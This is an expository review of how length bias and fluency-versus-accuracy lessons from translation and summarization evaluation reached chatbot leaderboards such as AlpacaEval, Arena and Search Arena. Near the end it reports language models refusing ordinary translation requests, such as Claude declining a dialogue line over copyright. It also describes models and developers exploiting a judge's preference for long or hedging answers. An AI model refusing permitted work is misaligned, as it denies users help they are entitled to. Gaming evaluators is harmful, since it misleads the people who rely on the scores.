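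The averages exaggerate the effect somewhat. Fomicheva and Specia deliberately chose sentences whose references differed most in their similarity to the machine translation, and one group of five raters may have been harsher than another. Agreement between individual raters is a better test. Kappa was 0.20 for pairs of raters who shared a reference and 0.16 for pairs who didn't, a significant but small difference. That may be why a later study found no significant bias under other conditions. Five bilingual raters who judged against the source instead of a reference reached 0.19, only slightly below the pairs who shared a reference.

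In August 2026, Gain and colleagues argued for this preference for the source on principle. Adequacy is by definition a relation between a translation and its source, so comparing a translation only with a reference measures its agreement with another translation instead. A reference can contain mistakes or settle a question that the source leaves open, sometimes because the target language's grammar forces a choice, such as a person's gender.

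They don't want to abolish references. An evaluator can use one as supporting evidence, but when the two texts conflict, the source should decide. COMET fails by this standard because it hardly uses the source it is given. Two newer metrics reacted much more when the researchers swapped in an unrelated source:

- XCOMET-XXL's average score fell from 0.85 to 0.44 with the wrong source, and to 0.24 with the wrong reference.
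- MetricX-24, for which lower scores are better, went from 3.2 to 12.5 with the wrong source and 15.6 with the wrong reference. For translations out of English, the two changes had about equally large effects.

An unrelated sentence is a crude test, however, because a metric could react strongly to it and still miss a dropped negation in a translation that otherwise matches the source almost entirely. There is also a practical reason to keep references. Gain and colleagues acknowledge that metrics without them often match human judgments less well, and the title of the overview of the 2025 conference's competition for automatic evaluators includes the phrase "References Still Help".

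## Which length lessons reached chatbot evaluation

Chatbot evaluators did not adopt the kind of statistical correction for length that Stiennon and colleagues had applied to Reddit summaries until 2024. They mostly did not adopt the other methods, which kept outputs to similar lengths or had raters allow for length.

### Answers with no agreed length

A summary has to be shorter than its source, and a rater can check the source for what a longer summary adds. Chatbots get requests for anything from the name of a capital city to a short story, often with no source text, so "the best answer under 48 tokens" makes no sense as a general task.

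Ouyang, Wu and colleagues faced this problem when they trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows written requests (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). About 46% of the requests were to generate text such as a story, 12% were open questions and only 4% were to summarize text. The researchers limited answers to about 1,000 tokens, more than 20 times the Reddit limit.

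Their instructions to raters for the final evaluations do list "Not giving overly long or rambling answers" as one of six examples of helpful behavior. Raters had to decide for themselves how much that mattered, and for most tasks the instructions put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. Raters also answered 11 yes-or-no questions about each answer. One asked whether the answer met any constraint in the request, such as a maximum of two paragraphs, but none asked whether it was too long.

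Ouyang and Wu had both worked on the Reddit and book summaries, and the InstructGPT paper follows the Reddit project's method closely. But it reports how often raters preferred each model without estimating what they would have preferred if the answers had been equally long. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. The paper gives no way to tell how much length contributed to that preference, though length can't explain all of it, because GPT-3 more often failed to attempt the task. For example, when asked in French for a story about a time-traveling frog, GPT-3 wrote more story prompts.

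Instructions to raters that don't mention length can also make answers longer. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it and listed the factors involved before saying that the pumpkin might break. Ouyang and colleagues had told raters to reward humility about what one knows. They suspect that this led raters to favor answers that hedge, and that the reward model learned this preference.

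### A correction for a model judge

AlpacaEval, a benchmark from Stanford researchers, uses a model in place of human raters. GPT-4 Turbo's answers to 805 requests are the baseline, and a judge based on the same model compares the tested model's answers with them. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer.

At first, the developers did not correct for length because human raters in their data had similar preferences. But the benchmark became a public leaderboard, and it was easy to exploit. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%. Telling it to be concise lowered the win rate to 22.9%.

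*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* corrects for this with a logistic regression. For a tested model *m*, the baseline *b* and a request *x*, it predicts

$$P(m \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\left(\frac{\text{len}_m - \text{len}_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

- $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the difference in quality between the models, like $q_A - q_B$ in the Reddit regression.
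- The middle term is the effect of length, where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences in length between the two models' answers. The function tanh makes the effect level off. An answer that is longer by *s* gets 76% of the maximum effect, and one longer by 2*s* gets 96%.
- In the last term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the request for the baseline, and the ψ values determine how much difficulty affects each model.

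If the two answers are equally long, the middle term is zero. Averaging the prediction from the remaining terms over all requests gives the length-controlled win rate, which varied much less with the instructions. GPT-4 Turbo scored 51.6% when told to be detailed and 41.9% when told to be concise.

The Reddit regression used the same slope for every system, whereas this one estimates a separate $\phi_m$ for each model. This allows for extra words helping some models more than others, but it also lets developers cheat. Suppose a developer cuts nearly all of a model's answers down to a few characters and leaves intact only the good ones that are about as long as the baseline's. The model now loses mainly when its answers are short, so the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length.

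When the researchers tried this with GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the corrected rate was 25.9%. They then added a mild penalty on large values of $\phi_m$, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model before it attributes them to length. This reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

The correction changed the leaderboard considerably:

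| Model | Average length in characters | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | Up 20 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4% | 32.7% | Up 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | Up 5 |
| Snorkel's Mistral model, best of 16 answers | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | Down 8 |

The new ranking was also closer to Chatbot Arena's human ranking. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation between them rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

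Removing the preference for length brought AlpacaEval closer to human votes on Arena, even though nobody had corrected those votes for length at the time. This is probably because some developers of open models had been optimizing for AlpacaEval. The models that lost the most places were mainly open ones trained on preferences, and the researchers think these may have exploited the judge's preference for long answers. Any points gained that way would have ranked them higher on AlpacaEval than on Arena.

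### Style control in Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength β and predicts the winner from the difference between the two strengths. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group behind the site added four style terms:

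$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4\right)$$

Each *z* measures how the two answers differ in one respect: length in tokens, number of headers, number of bold passages or number of lists. For length, the measure is

$$\frac{\text{len}_A - \text{len}_B}{\text{len}_A + \text{len}_B}$$

which LMSYS then rescales. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. An answer of 40 tokens is very different from one of 20, while 520 tokens is nearly the same as 500. AlpacaEval's measure treats both gaps as 20 extra units.

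Arena's measure is closer to the one in the Reddit regression than it looks, because

$$\frac{a - b}{a + b} = \tanh\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{a}{b}\right)$$

Arena's measure and the logarithm that Stiennon and colleagues used both depend only on the ratio of the two lengths. For small differences, Arena's measure is about half the logarithm, but it levels off as the ratio grows. For an answer twice as long as the other, Arena's measure is 0.33 and the logarithm is 0.69. For one ten times as long, they are 0.82 and 2.30.

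| Part of the regression | Reddit summaries (2020) | *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* | LMSYS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Trained human raters | GPT-4 Turbo | Visitors to the site |
| Measure of length | Logarithm of the ratio | Difference, leveling off | Difference divided by the sum |
| Slope for length | One for all systems | One for each model | One for all models |
| Other terms | None | Difficulty of the request | Headers, bold passages, lists |

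Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for the other two measures. If the rescaling gives each measure a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival would beat it 56% of the time.

The coefficient for one feature also depends on which other features an evaluator includes. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Longer answers tend to have more lists, so the coefficient for lists then included some of the effect of length.

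The table shows how some overall ranks changed. (Models can share a rank.)

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The top model, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first throughout. Grok-2 mini fell 12 places, the largest drop. Grok-2 mini and GPT-4o mini, both small models, had originally ranked level with the much larger Llama 3.1 405B.

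LMSYS acknowledges that these estimates are observational. A model that reasons step by step may write answers that are both longer and more often correct, and the regression would then remove some of the credit it deserved. LMSYS said it looked forward to running randomized trials of length and formatting. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) extended the method to emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* and wrote that their analysis was still observational.

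Neither of the 2024 corrections cites Stiennon and colleagues. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* takes its approach from the literature on causal inference, while LMSYS calls the method a standard technique in statistics and cites *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* as a recent example. But both cite Park and colleagues, who had worked with the Reddit comparisons, so there is an indirect link. Chatbot researchers seem more likely to have reinvented the correction than to have inherited it.

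### Corrections in 2025 and 2026

The site, now called Arena, still maintains style-controlled scores for text. In a 2026 discussion on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, *Text style control is out of sync*, andreferretti pointed out that a new Gemini model was missing from the scores, and Arena's staff added it. Arena's website also still carries Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang's original explanation, *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, with the same four features.

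Arena has continued to add terms to the regression. In March 2026, it began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons between two models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in these comparisons favored the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. In May, Arena added a term for each bias. The log has no entry for a change to the length and formatting terms between late April and late October.

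Other leaderboards have adopted the approach. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking based on votes that users cast during their own conversations. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. That gap is about 40 times the maximum length of a Reddit summary, so these figures don't contradict the much weaker effect on Reddit. The win rates also reflect any real difference in quality between the long and short answers.

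Scale AI's regression controls for length, formatting and loading time. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth place and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth, while Claude Opus 4 rose from sixth to third. Users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may associate a wait with more careful thought, but adds that the regression could have left out another trait that slow answers share.

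According to its *Product Changelog*, Arena launched AutoEvals in July 2026 to rank models with reward models based on millions of users' preferences. The leaderboard's style control doesn't carry over to these reward models, which would need their own length correction.

### Do people want the extra words?

The developer of a talkative chatbot could reply that people like fuller answers, so a correction takes away votes that the model deserved.

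*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* tries to separate useful length from padding. It divides an answer's quality into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency, and "information mass", the amount of information in the answer. The researchers estimate information mass with conditional entropy, a statistical measure of information. They had GPT-4 answer the AlpacaEval requests in various ways, and a GPT-4 judge compared these answers with GPT-4's ordinary ones.

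Pasting the same answer three times made it longer without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also did much worse than ordinary ones. Detailed answers won more often than ordinary ones, and concise answers won less often. The judge evidently responded to more than length. But repetition and unrelated details are crude padding, and a judge could reject them while still rewarding a true, relevant sentence that the reader didn't need. Entropy doesn't measure whether information is useful to the person who asked.

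The researchers also had GPT-4 answer every request at five different lengths. The ordinary answers they used for comparison averaged 364 words.

| Requested length in words | Actual average | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 | 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

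Since one model wrote all the answers, these figures isolate the effect of length better than a comparison between models does. The correction removed most of the effect up to about 700 words. For the longest answers, it lowered the win rate far below 50%, although the raw win rate had dropped only slightly. That estimate is unreliable because few of those answers can have been close in length to the baseline's.

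The answers at fixed lengths then served as new baselines. In this scheme, called AdapAlpaca, the judge compares each answer with a baseline answer from the same length range, so no regression is needed. Twenty-five people who worked in technology and knew about language models also compared the answers against both the ordinary and the length-matched baselines. The table gives the win rates of GPT-4's answers to three kinds of instruction.

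| Instruction to GPT-4 | People, ordinary baseline | People, matched baseline | Length-controlled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 29.6% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 58.9% | 49.4% |

People strongly disliked the concise answers, so the preference for length is not unique to model judges. Matching the lengths reduced the advantage of the detailed answers, but the concise answers still lost most of the time, perhaps because many were well under the matched baseline's average of 146 words.

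The researchers compare the last column with the first and conclude that the length-controlled estimate agrees poorly with people. That seems a little unfair, because the estimate is supposed to predict preferences at equal length. When it is compared with the matched results instead, its errors shrink from 24, 7 and 17 points to 6, 2 and 10. But even then, it was 18 and 22 points too high for concise answers by two other models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B. A developer who wants to know how people would compare answers of similar length should trust actual comparisons of such answers over the estimate.

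People don't always prefer longer answers. In one example, the task was to say whether a tweet calling a woman an idiot was offensive. The GPT-4 judge preferred an answer of about 600 words, while people preferred one of about 200.

This study comes closer than the leaderboards to testing how length affects human raters, but an instruction to be detailed changes an answer's content as well as its length. *JudgmentBench* had the same problem when it lengthened weak texts.

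### What chatbot evaluators left behind

| Practice in summarization | Use in chatbot evaluation |
|---|---|
| Estimating preferences at equal length | AlpacaEval and Arena since 2024, later Scale AI |
| Setting a common length | Only a cap of about 1,000 tokens for InstructGPT |
| Asking raters how good a text is for its length | Only a warning against rambling for InstructGPT |
| Comparing texts of matched length | AdapAlpaca, but not Arena's or Scale AI's rankings |
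| Reporting lengths beside scores | AlpacaEval and Scale AI, but not LMSYS's announcement |

Some of these omissions have good reasons. Arena can't set a sensible length limit in advance because its visitors' requests are unpredictable. Matching answers by length is easy for AlpacaEval, which has a fixed set of 805 requests, but harder for Arena, which constantly receives new ones. Arena could count only votes between answers of similar length, but it would have to discard many other votes.

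Asking voters to judge how good each answer is for its length would also be difficult. The raters of the book summaries had detailed guidelines and did the task repeatedly. About 60% of Scale AI's users took part in three comparisons or fewer, which is hardly enough to learn an unfamiliar rule. This difficulty doesn't explain why InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors weren't given the instruction, since they had training and a chat room where researchers answered their questions. Several of the researchers had used the instruction successfully a year earlier. They may have thought it unsuitable for such varied requests, but the paper doesn't discuss it.

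Reporting lengths would take almost no effort. LMSYS released its votes with the length and formatting of each answer, so anyone can calculate how much each model wrote. The announcement shows that Grok-2 mini dropped nine places when LMSYS controlled for length, but not how long its answers were.

Researchers still match lengths when the task has a natural length. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, tested whether language models prefer summaries by other models to those by people. They kept only articles whose human-written summary was 95 to 105 words long, which left 286 news articles and 276 how-to articles, and asked the models for summaries of around 100 words. The nine judges, all language models, rarely chose the human summary. A preference for longer text is unlikely to explain this result, provided that the models kept to the requested length. Matching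 lengths meant discarding about 86% of the articles, and the results may not hold for summaries of other lengths.

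## Which fluency lessons reached chatbot evaluation

Translation evaluators dealt with errors hidden by fluent writing by hiring raters who could read the source language, giving them the source text, and having them mark individual errors. Chatbot evaluators adopted little of this. The best-known rankings still depend on users choosing between two well-written answers, often without being able to tell whether either is correct.

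### Why the problem carries over

By 2023, bad grammar had almost disappeared from language models' answers. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowd workers to look for ten kinds of error in texts mostly from four models. The workers found bad grammar or spelling in about 1% of the texts.

A chatbot user usually has no source text to check an answer against, and may have asked the question because they don't know the answer. That puts them in much the same position as the museum visitors who knew no Spanish. They could look the answer up, but voting sites don't require it. (This matters less for a poem or a travel idea, which users can judge by reading it.)

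*The Decision to Verify* (2026) tested people who used a chatbot to answer questions. Those who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot's first answer was right and worse when it was wrong. Some participants apparently agreed with it either way.

### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues tested whether an answer's style affects how many errors raters notice. They had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to sound assertive or cautious, or to use simple or complex language. Crowd workers marked the errors and were told to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, while the researchers carefully checked a smaller sample. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found an error, excluding refusals.

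| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, careful check | Misstates the request, crowd | Misstates the request, careful check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

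Without special instructions, crowd workers flagged about a fifth as many answers for factual errors as the researchers did. They flagged less than a tenth as many assertive answers as the researchers, but more than half as many cautious ones. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which may be why they contained fewer errors.

The evidence that raters missed most errors is stronger than the evidence that an assertive tone made them miss more. The researchers checked about 60 answers for each instruction, so 24.6% is only about 14 wrong answers. They also acknowledge that their check wasn't strictly unbiased.

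The last two columns are the closest parallel to translation. A summary that changes what the article said, for example, misstates the request. Raters could see the article and needed no outside knowledge, but they flagged only a third as many ordinary answers as the researchers did.

In a related experiment, one group of raters marked errors and another gave the same answers an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, much more than factual errors or misstatements did. The experiment also included answers written for a different request, and raters marked these as less factual, although they were told to judge facts regardless of the request. Their general impression of an answer seems to have influenced their judgments of specific errors, as translation researchers had long suspected of adequacy scores.

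### Planted errors

For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the length and adding factual, spelling or grammatical errors. They edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 hadn't followed instructions. For a question about stress, the answer with major factual errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and a made-up combination of flute-playing and yoga.

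Crowd workers compared the answers in pairs, 5,280 in all, and had to wait 20 seconds before they could submit a choice. Twenty people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country judged a sample of 200 pairs. Wu and Aji call them experts, though they weren't specialists in the topics. The researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts the result:

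$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

| Type of answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Grammatical errors, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |

Crowd workers penalized brevity by 121 Elo points, bad grammar by 76 and major factual errors by 66. The experts penalized major factual errors by 270 points, far more than brevity or bad grammar. Under the Elo formula, a long answer with major factual errors would beat a short correct one 58% of the time among crowd workers and 31% among experts.

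The crowd penalized factual errors no more than grammatical ones, and greater length could make up for factual errors. The two penalties were too similar to show that grammar mattered more to the crowd. The experts' ratings are based on far fewer comparisons, but a gap of 270 points is too large to dismiss easily.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Both studies used old models, and answers from current models probably contain fewer obvious errors. Newer experiments suggest that readers still can't detect false statements from the writing alone.

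Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, asked 81 people to rate from 0 to 10 how factual short academic summaries seemed. Some were accurate, and others were fluent fabrications, such as an account of silk production under a nonexistent Hua Dynasty. The researchers excluded anyone who claimed expertise in the topics.

| What readers saw with the summary | Fabricated | True |
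|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.28 | 5.78 |
| A "Made with AI" label | 5.04 | 6.70 |
| A panel showing how many claims had support | 3.93 | 8.08 |

Without help, readers rated the fabricated summaries slightly higher on average than the true one, though not significantly. But the true summary in that condition was about quantum computing, while the fabricated ones were about silk and matcha. If people find quantum computing harder to believe, the difference in topic could have hidden some ability to tell true from false. The gap with the panel was much larger, but the panel was always right, which a real one wouldn't be.

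In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate several language models over three rounds. The evaluators often confused correctness with relevance, consistency and other criteria. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface features and let well-written wrong answers pass.

Some evidence also comes from ordinary conversations. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) fact-checked 50 conversations and found factual claims in 12 of the responses. Nine of those responses contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented books by real authors. In two cases, the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up.

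None of these newer studies repeated Hosking and colleagues' comparison with current models, so raters may now miss a larger or smaller share of errors than in that study. The newer studies do support the idea that readers need something besides the text to judge whether it is true.

### Evidence in front of the rater

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that when LMSYS ran Chatbot Arena, voters could pick an answer, call a tie or reject both. The procedure supplied no evidence about which answer was correct.

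In March 2025, the site added a section for models that search the web and cite what they find. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analyzed about 12,000 votes from the section's first seven weeks. These voters did have evidence, because they could follow the citations. The researchers added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry model, as LMSYS had done with length and formatting, and found that voters favored answers with more citations.

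To test whether citations had to be relevant to win votes, the researchers used a language model to compare individual claims with the web pages cited for them. Citations that supported their claims had a coefficient of 0.285, and irrelevant citations had one of 0.273. The analysis is correlational, but it suggests that many voters took a citation as a sign of quality without opening it. If so, citations can mislead as fluent prose can, by making an answer look reliable.

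*OmniScientist* (2025) reports something similar for literature reviews. Answers with more citations consistently scored higher, even when they barely discussed the works they cited.

### Raters able to check the content

Researchers who judge answers in their own field seem to be better at telling supporting citations from irrelevant ones. On *SciArena* (2025), a platform where researchers compare answers to scientific questions, supporting citations had a positive coefficient (0.155) and irrelevant ones a negative one. Length also mattered less than on Search Arena, with a coefficient of 0.141 compared with 0.33.

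*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 12,249 of these comparisons, which came from 102 researchers with access to the cited sources. It reported each feature's effect as the change in an answer's chance of winning when its lead over the other answer on that feature grew by one standard deviation.

| Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|
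| More varied sources | +1.8 points |
| More citations in total | −3.5 points |
| Longer answer | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| More content that the other answer lacks | +4.2 points |

Length no longer helped an answer once the analysis accounted for its unique content, so these expert raters apparently rewarded long answers for what they added. Four language models judged the same pairs without access to the sources and responded more strongly than the experts to varied sources, by 5.2 to 7.5 points. Replacing expert raters with a model can therefore increase the influence of citations and remove the ability to check them.

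Comparing the two platforms can't show whether expertise or the type of question made the difference. Expertise is also a matter of degree. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) asked experts to reconsider cases where their judgment of an answer's relevance differed from a language model's. Experts working just outside their specialty deferred to the model significantly more often than those working within it, who tended to regard the disagreement as subjective.

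General-purpose platforms can't easily require expertise, but they can check that voters pay attention. *RSI Arena* (2026), which ran partly at a research conference, counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers. It also mixed in pairs in which one answer was off-topic, and voters passed 100 of the 102 tests in the first stage. Such tests are easy to pass, though, and Hosking and colleagues' raters passed a similar one more than 97% of the time but still overlooked most factual errors. A planted factual error would be a better test, and closer to the damaged translations that Graham and colleagues used.

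### Marking errors and checking claims

The nearest equivalent of MQM for chatbots is to split an answer into separate claims and check each one. Miroyan and colleagues did this automatically in three steps:

1. A language model split the answer into claims and paired each with its citation.
2. A program retrieved the cited web page.
3. A language model decided whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant.

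The researchers used the results to study what voters rewarded, not to rank the models. They checked only about 800 of the 24,069 conversations because of the cost and because pages were hard to retrieve.

Claim checking covers less than MQM. It doesn't measure awkward writing, and unless the evaluator adds weights, it counts a wrong publication year as much as a wrong dose of medicine. It also can't detect omissions, because it checks only the claims an answer contains, whereas the RoSE study checked summaries against lists of facts. A medical answer can therefore pass because all its claims are correct, even if it leaves out a crucial warning.

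A source that supports a claim may also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues built a working version of their panel that searched the web for each claim, and tested it on 200 answers, 41 of which a language model had labeled false. They measured how often the checker would rate a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a true one, where guessing gives 0.5. Ranking answers by the amount of supporting evidence scored 0.47. Many of the questions invited common misconceptions, which many web pages repeat. Generating five answers and checking whether they contradicted each other did better, at 0.60, but this can't catch an error that the model makes every time. The working panel therefore could not help readers nearly as much as the perfect one did.

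Human experts can mark errors more reliably, and researchers have begun to define which errors they should look for. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) presents error categories for answers about scholarly papers, developed by observing specialists. One specialist checked the paper to see whether the system had referred to the right sections. Most preferred an answer that admitted its limits over an unreliable attempt. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers, by contrast, gave their lowest overall scores to cautious answers.

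### Separate scores

Wu and Aji say their remedy was inspired by translation evaluation, which separates fluency from adequacy, and by MQM in particular. They asked judges to compare answers separately for accuracy, helpfulness and language, and calculated an Elo rating for each criterion.

Judging accuracy separately worked when GPT-4 was the judge. When it gave one overall verdict, GPT-4 rated long answers with several minor factual errors above short correct ones, with ratings of 1206 and 1096. When it judged accuracy alone, it rated the short correct answers higher, 1158 to 993.

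Asking for a separate accuracy score didn't help the crowd workers. Among short answers, they rated correct ones at 963 for accuracy and ones with major factual errors at 955. People may lack the knowledge or patience to check accuracy even when asked about it. The experts didn't fully separate the scores either. For *language*, they rated long answers with major factual errors at 1010 and misspelled but correct ones at 1039.

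The main voting platforms still collect a single overall verdict. Compar:IA, a French arena with government backing, presents its ranking as a measure of preference, and *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) stresses that such rankings don't directly measure factual accuracy. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues that these rankings favor answers that seem helpful and do little to ensure they are correct. Style control doesn't solve this, because it has no term for whether an answer is true.

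| Remedy in translation | Use in chatbot evaluation |
|---|---|
| Evidence in front of the rater | Citations on Search Arena and *SciArena*, but none in ordinary Chatbot Arena votes |
| Raters able to check the content | *SciArena* and other specialist projects |
| Marking individual errors | Research studies, and automatic claim checks on a sample of Search Arena conversations |
| Separate scores | Research studies and InstructGPT's yes-or-no questions, but not the public votes |

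### What stands in the way

Most requests to chatbots don't have a single correct answer. Even on Search Arena, where people went to use models that search the web, only 19.3% of requests were simple factual lookups. Others asked for an analysis, a recommendation or a piece of writing, and two very different responses to such a request can both be good.

Users also know best what they wanted, so an outside expert can check an answer's facts but can't fully replace the user's judgment of whether it helped. When three experts reviewed 100 votes from Search Arena, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties.

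Careful evaluation also costs more. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 for each pair of answers that a rater checked for errors, twice what they paid for a pair with overall scores. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports spending almost £800 on crowdsourced annotations that were of poor quality despite several pilot rounds. Only 24% of the workers passed an attention check designed to be easy. The paper concludes that crowd workers are unsuitable for tasks with long texts and subjective judgments.

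These are good reasons to keep the overall vote for open-ended requests, but weaker reasons not to check facts separately. An evaluator could pay experts to mark errors in the answers to a sample of factual questions, much as WMT already pays professional translators to judge a limited set of texts.

### When chatbots translate

Chatbots have also caused problems for translation evaluation, which is designed for systems that return only a single translation. In *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs*, Briakou, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined entries in eight languages from eight language models at the 2024 WMT conference. Some models refused to translate, offered several versions or added comments.

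The most common problem was that models refused to translate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, declined to translate a line of dialogue because it might be under copyright. When models added something to a translation, it was usually an alternative version, and the reason was usually that the source was short and lacked context. Asked for the German for "more miniature stuff", Gemini 1.5 Pro gave two options and explained that one was more colloquial.

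The share of source segments that drew such a response from at least one model ranged from 5% for German to 13% for Czech. Gemini 1.5 Pro produced the most, while GPT-4 and Aya 23 produced almost none. The researchers then removed those segments for every model and ranked the systems again. By an automatic metric, Gemini was in the top group for two of the eight languages before the removal and six after it.

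Human ratings changed too. The table shows MQM scores for translations into German, where lower is better.

| Model | All segments | Without the affected segments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.58 | 1.59 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.20 | 1.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.28 | 1.56 |

Gemini and Claude moved from the second group into the first, joining GPT-4. In Spanish, Gemini rose from the third group to the second, but GPT-4 remained alone in the first. Raters had no suitable category for the extra text, so they marked it inconsistently as an addition, an omission or a failure to translate, with penalties from 5 to 25 points.

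Briakou and colleagues, who work at Google, the maker of Gemini, conclude that the evaluation unfairly penalized verbose models. This is convincing when a model offers alternative translations, because a person who wants to translate an ambiguous phrase may well prefer two labeled options to one guess. It is less convincing for refusals, because a user who needs a translation and gets none has a legitimate complaint. Removing those segments discards real failures along with the helpful notes.

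The researchers found that telling a model to output only the translation works quite well. This makes the scores easier to compare, but it keeps the model from pointing out ambiguities the reader would want to know about.
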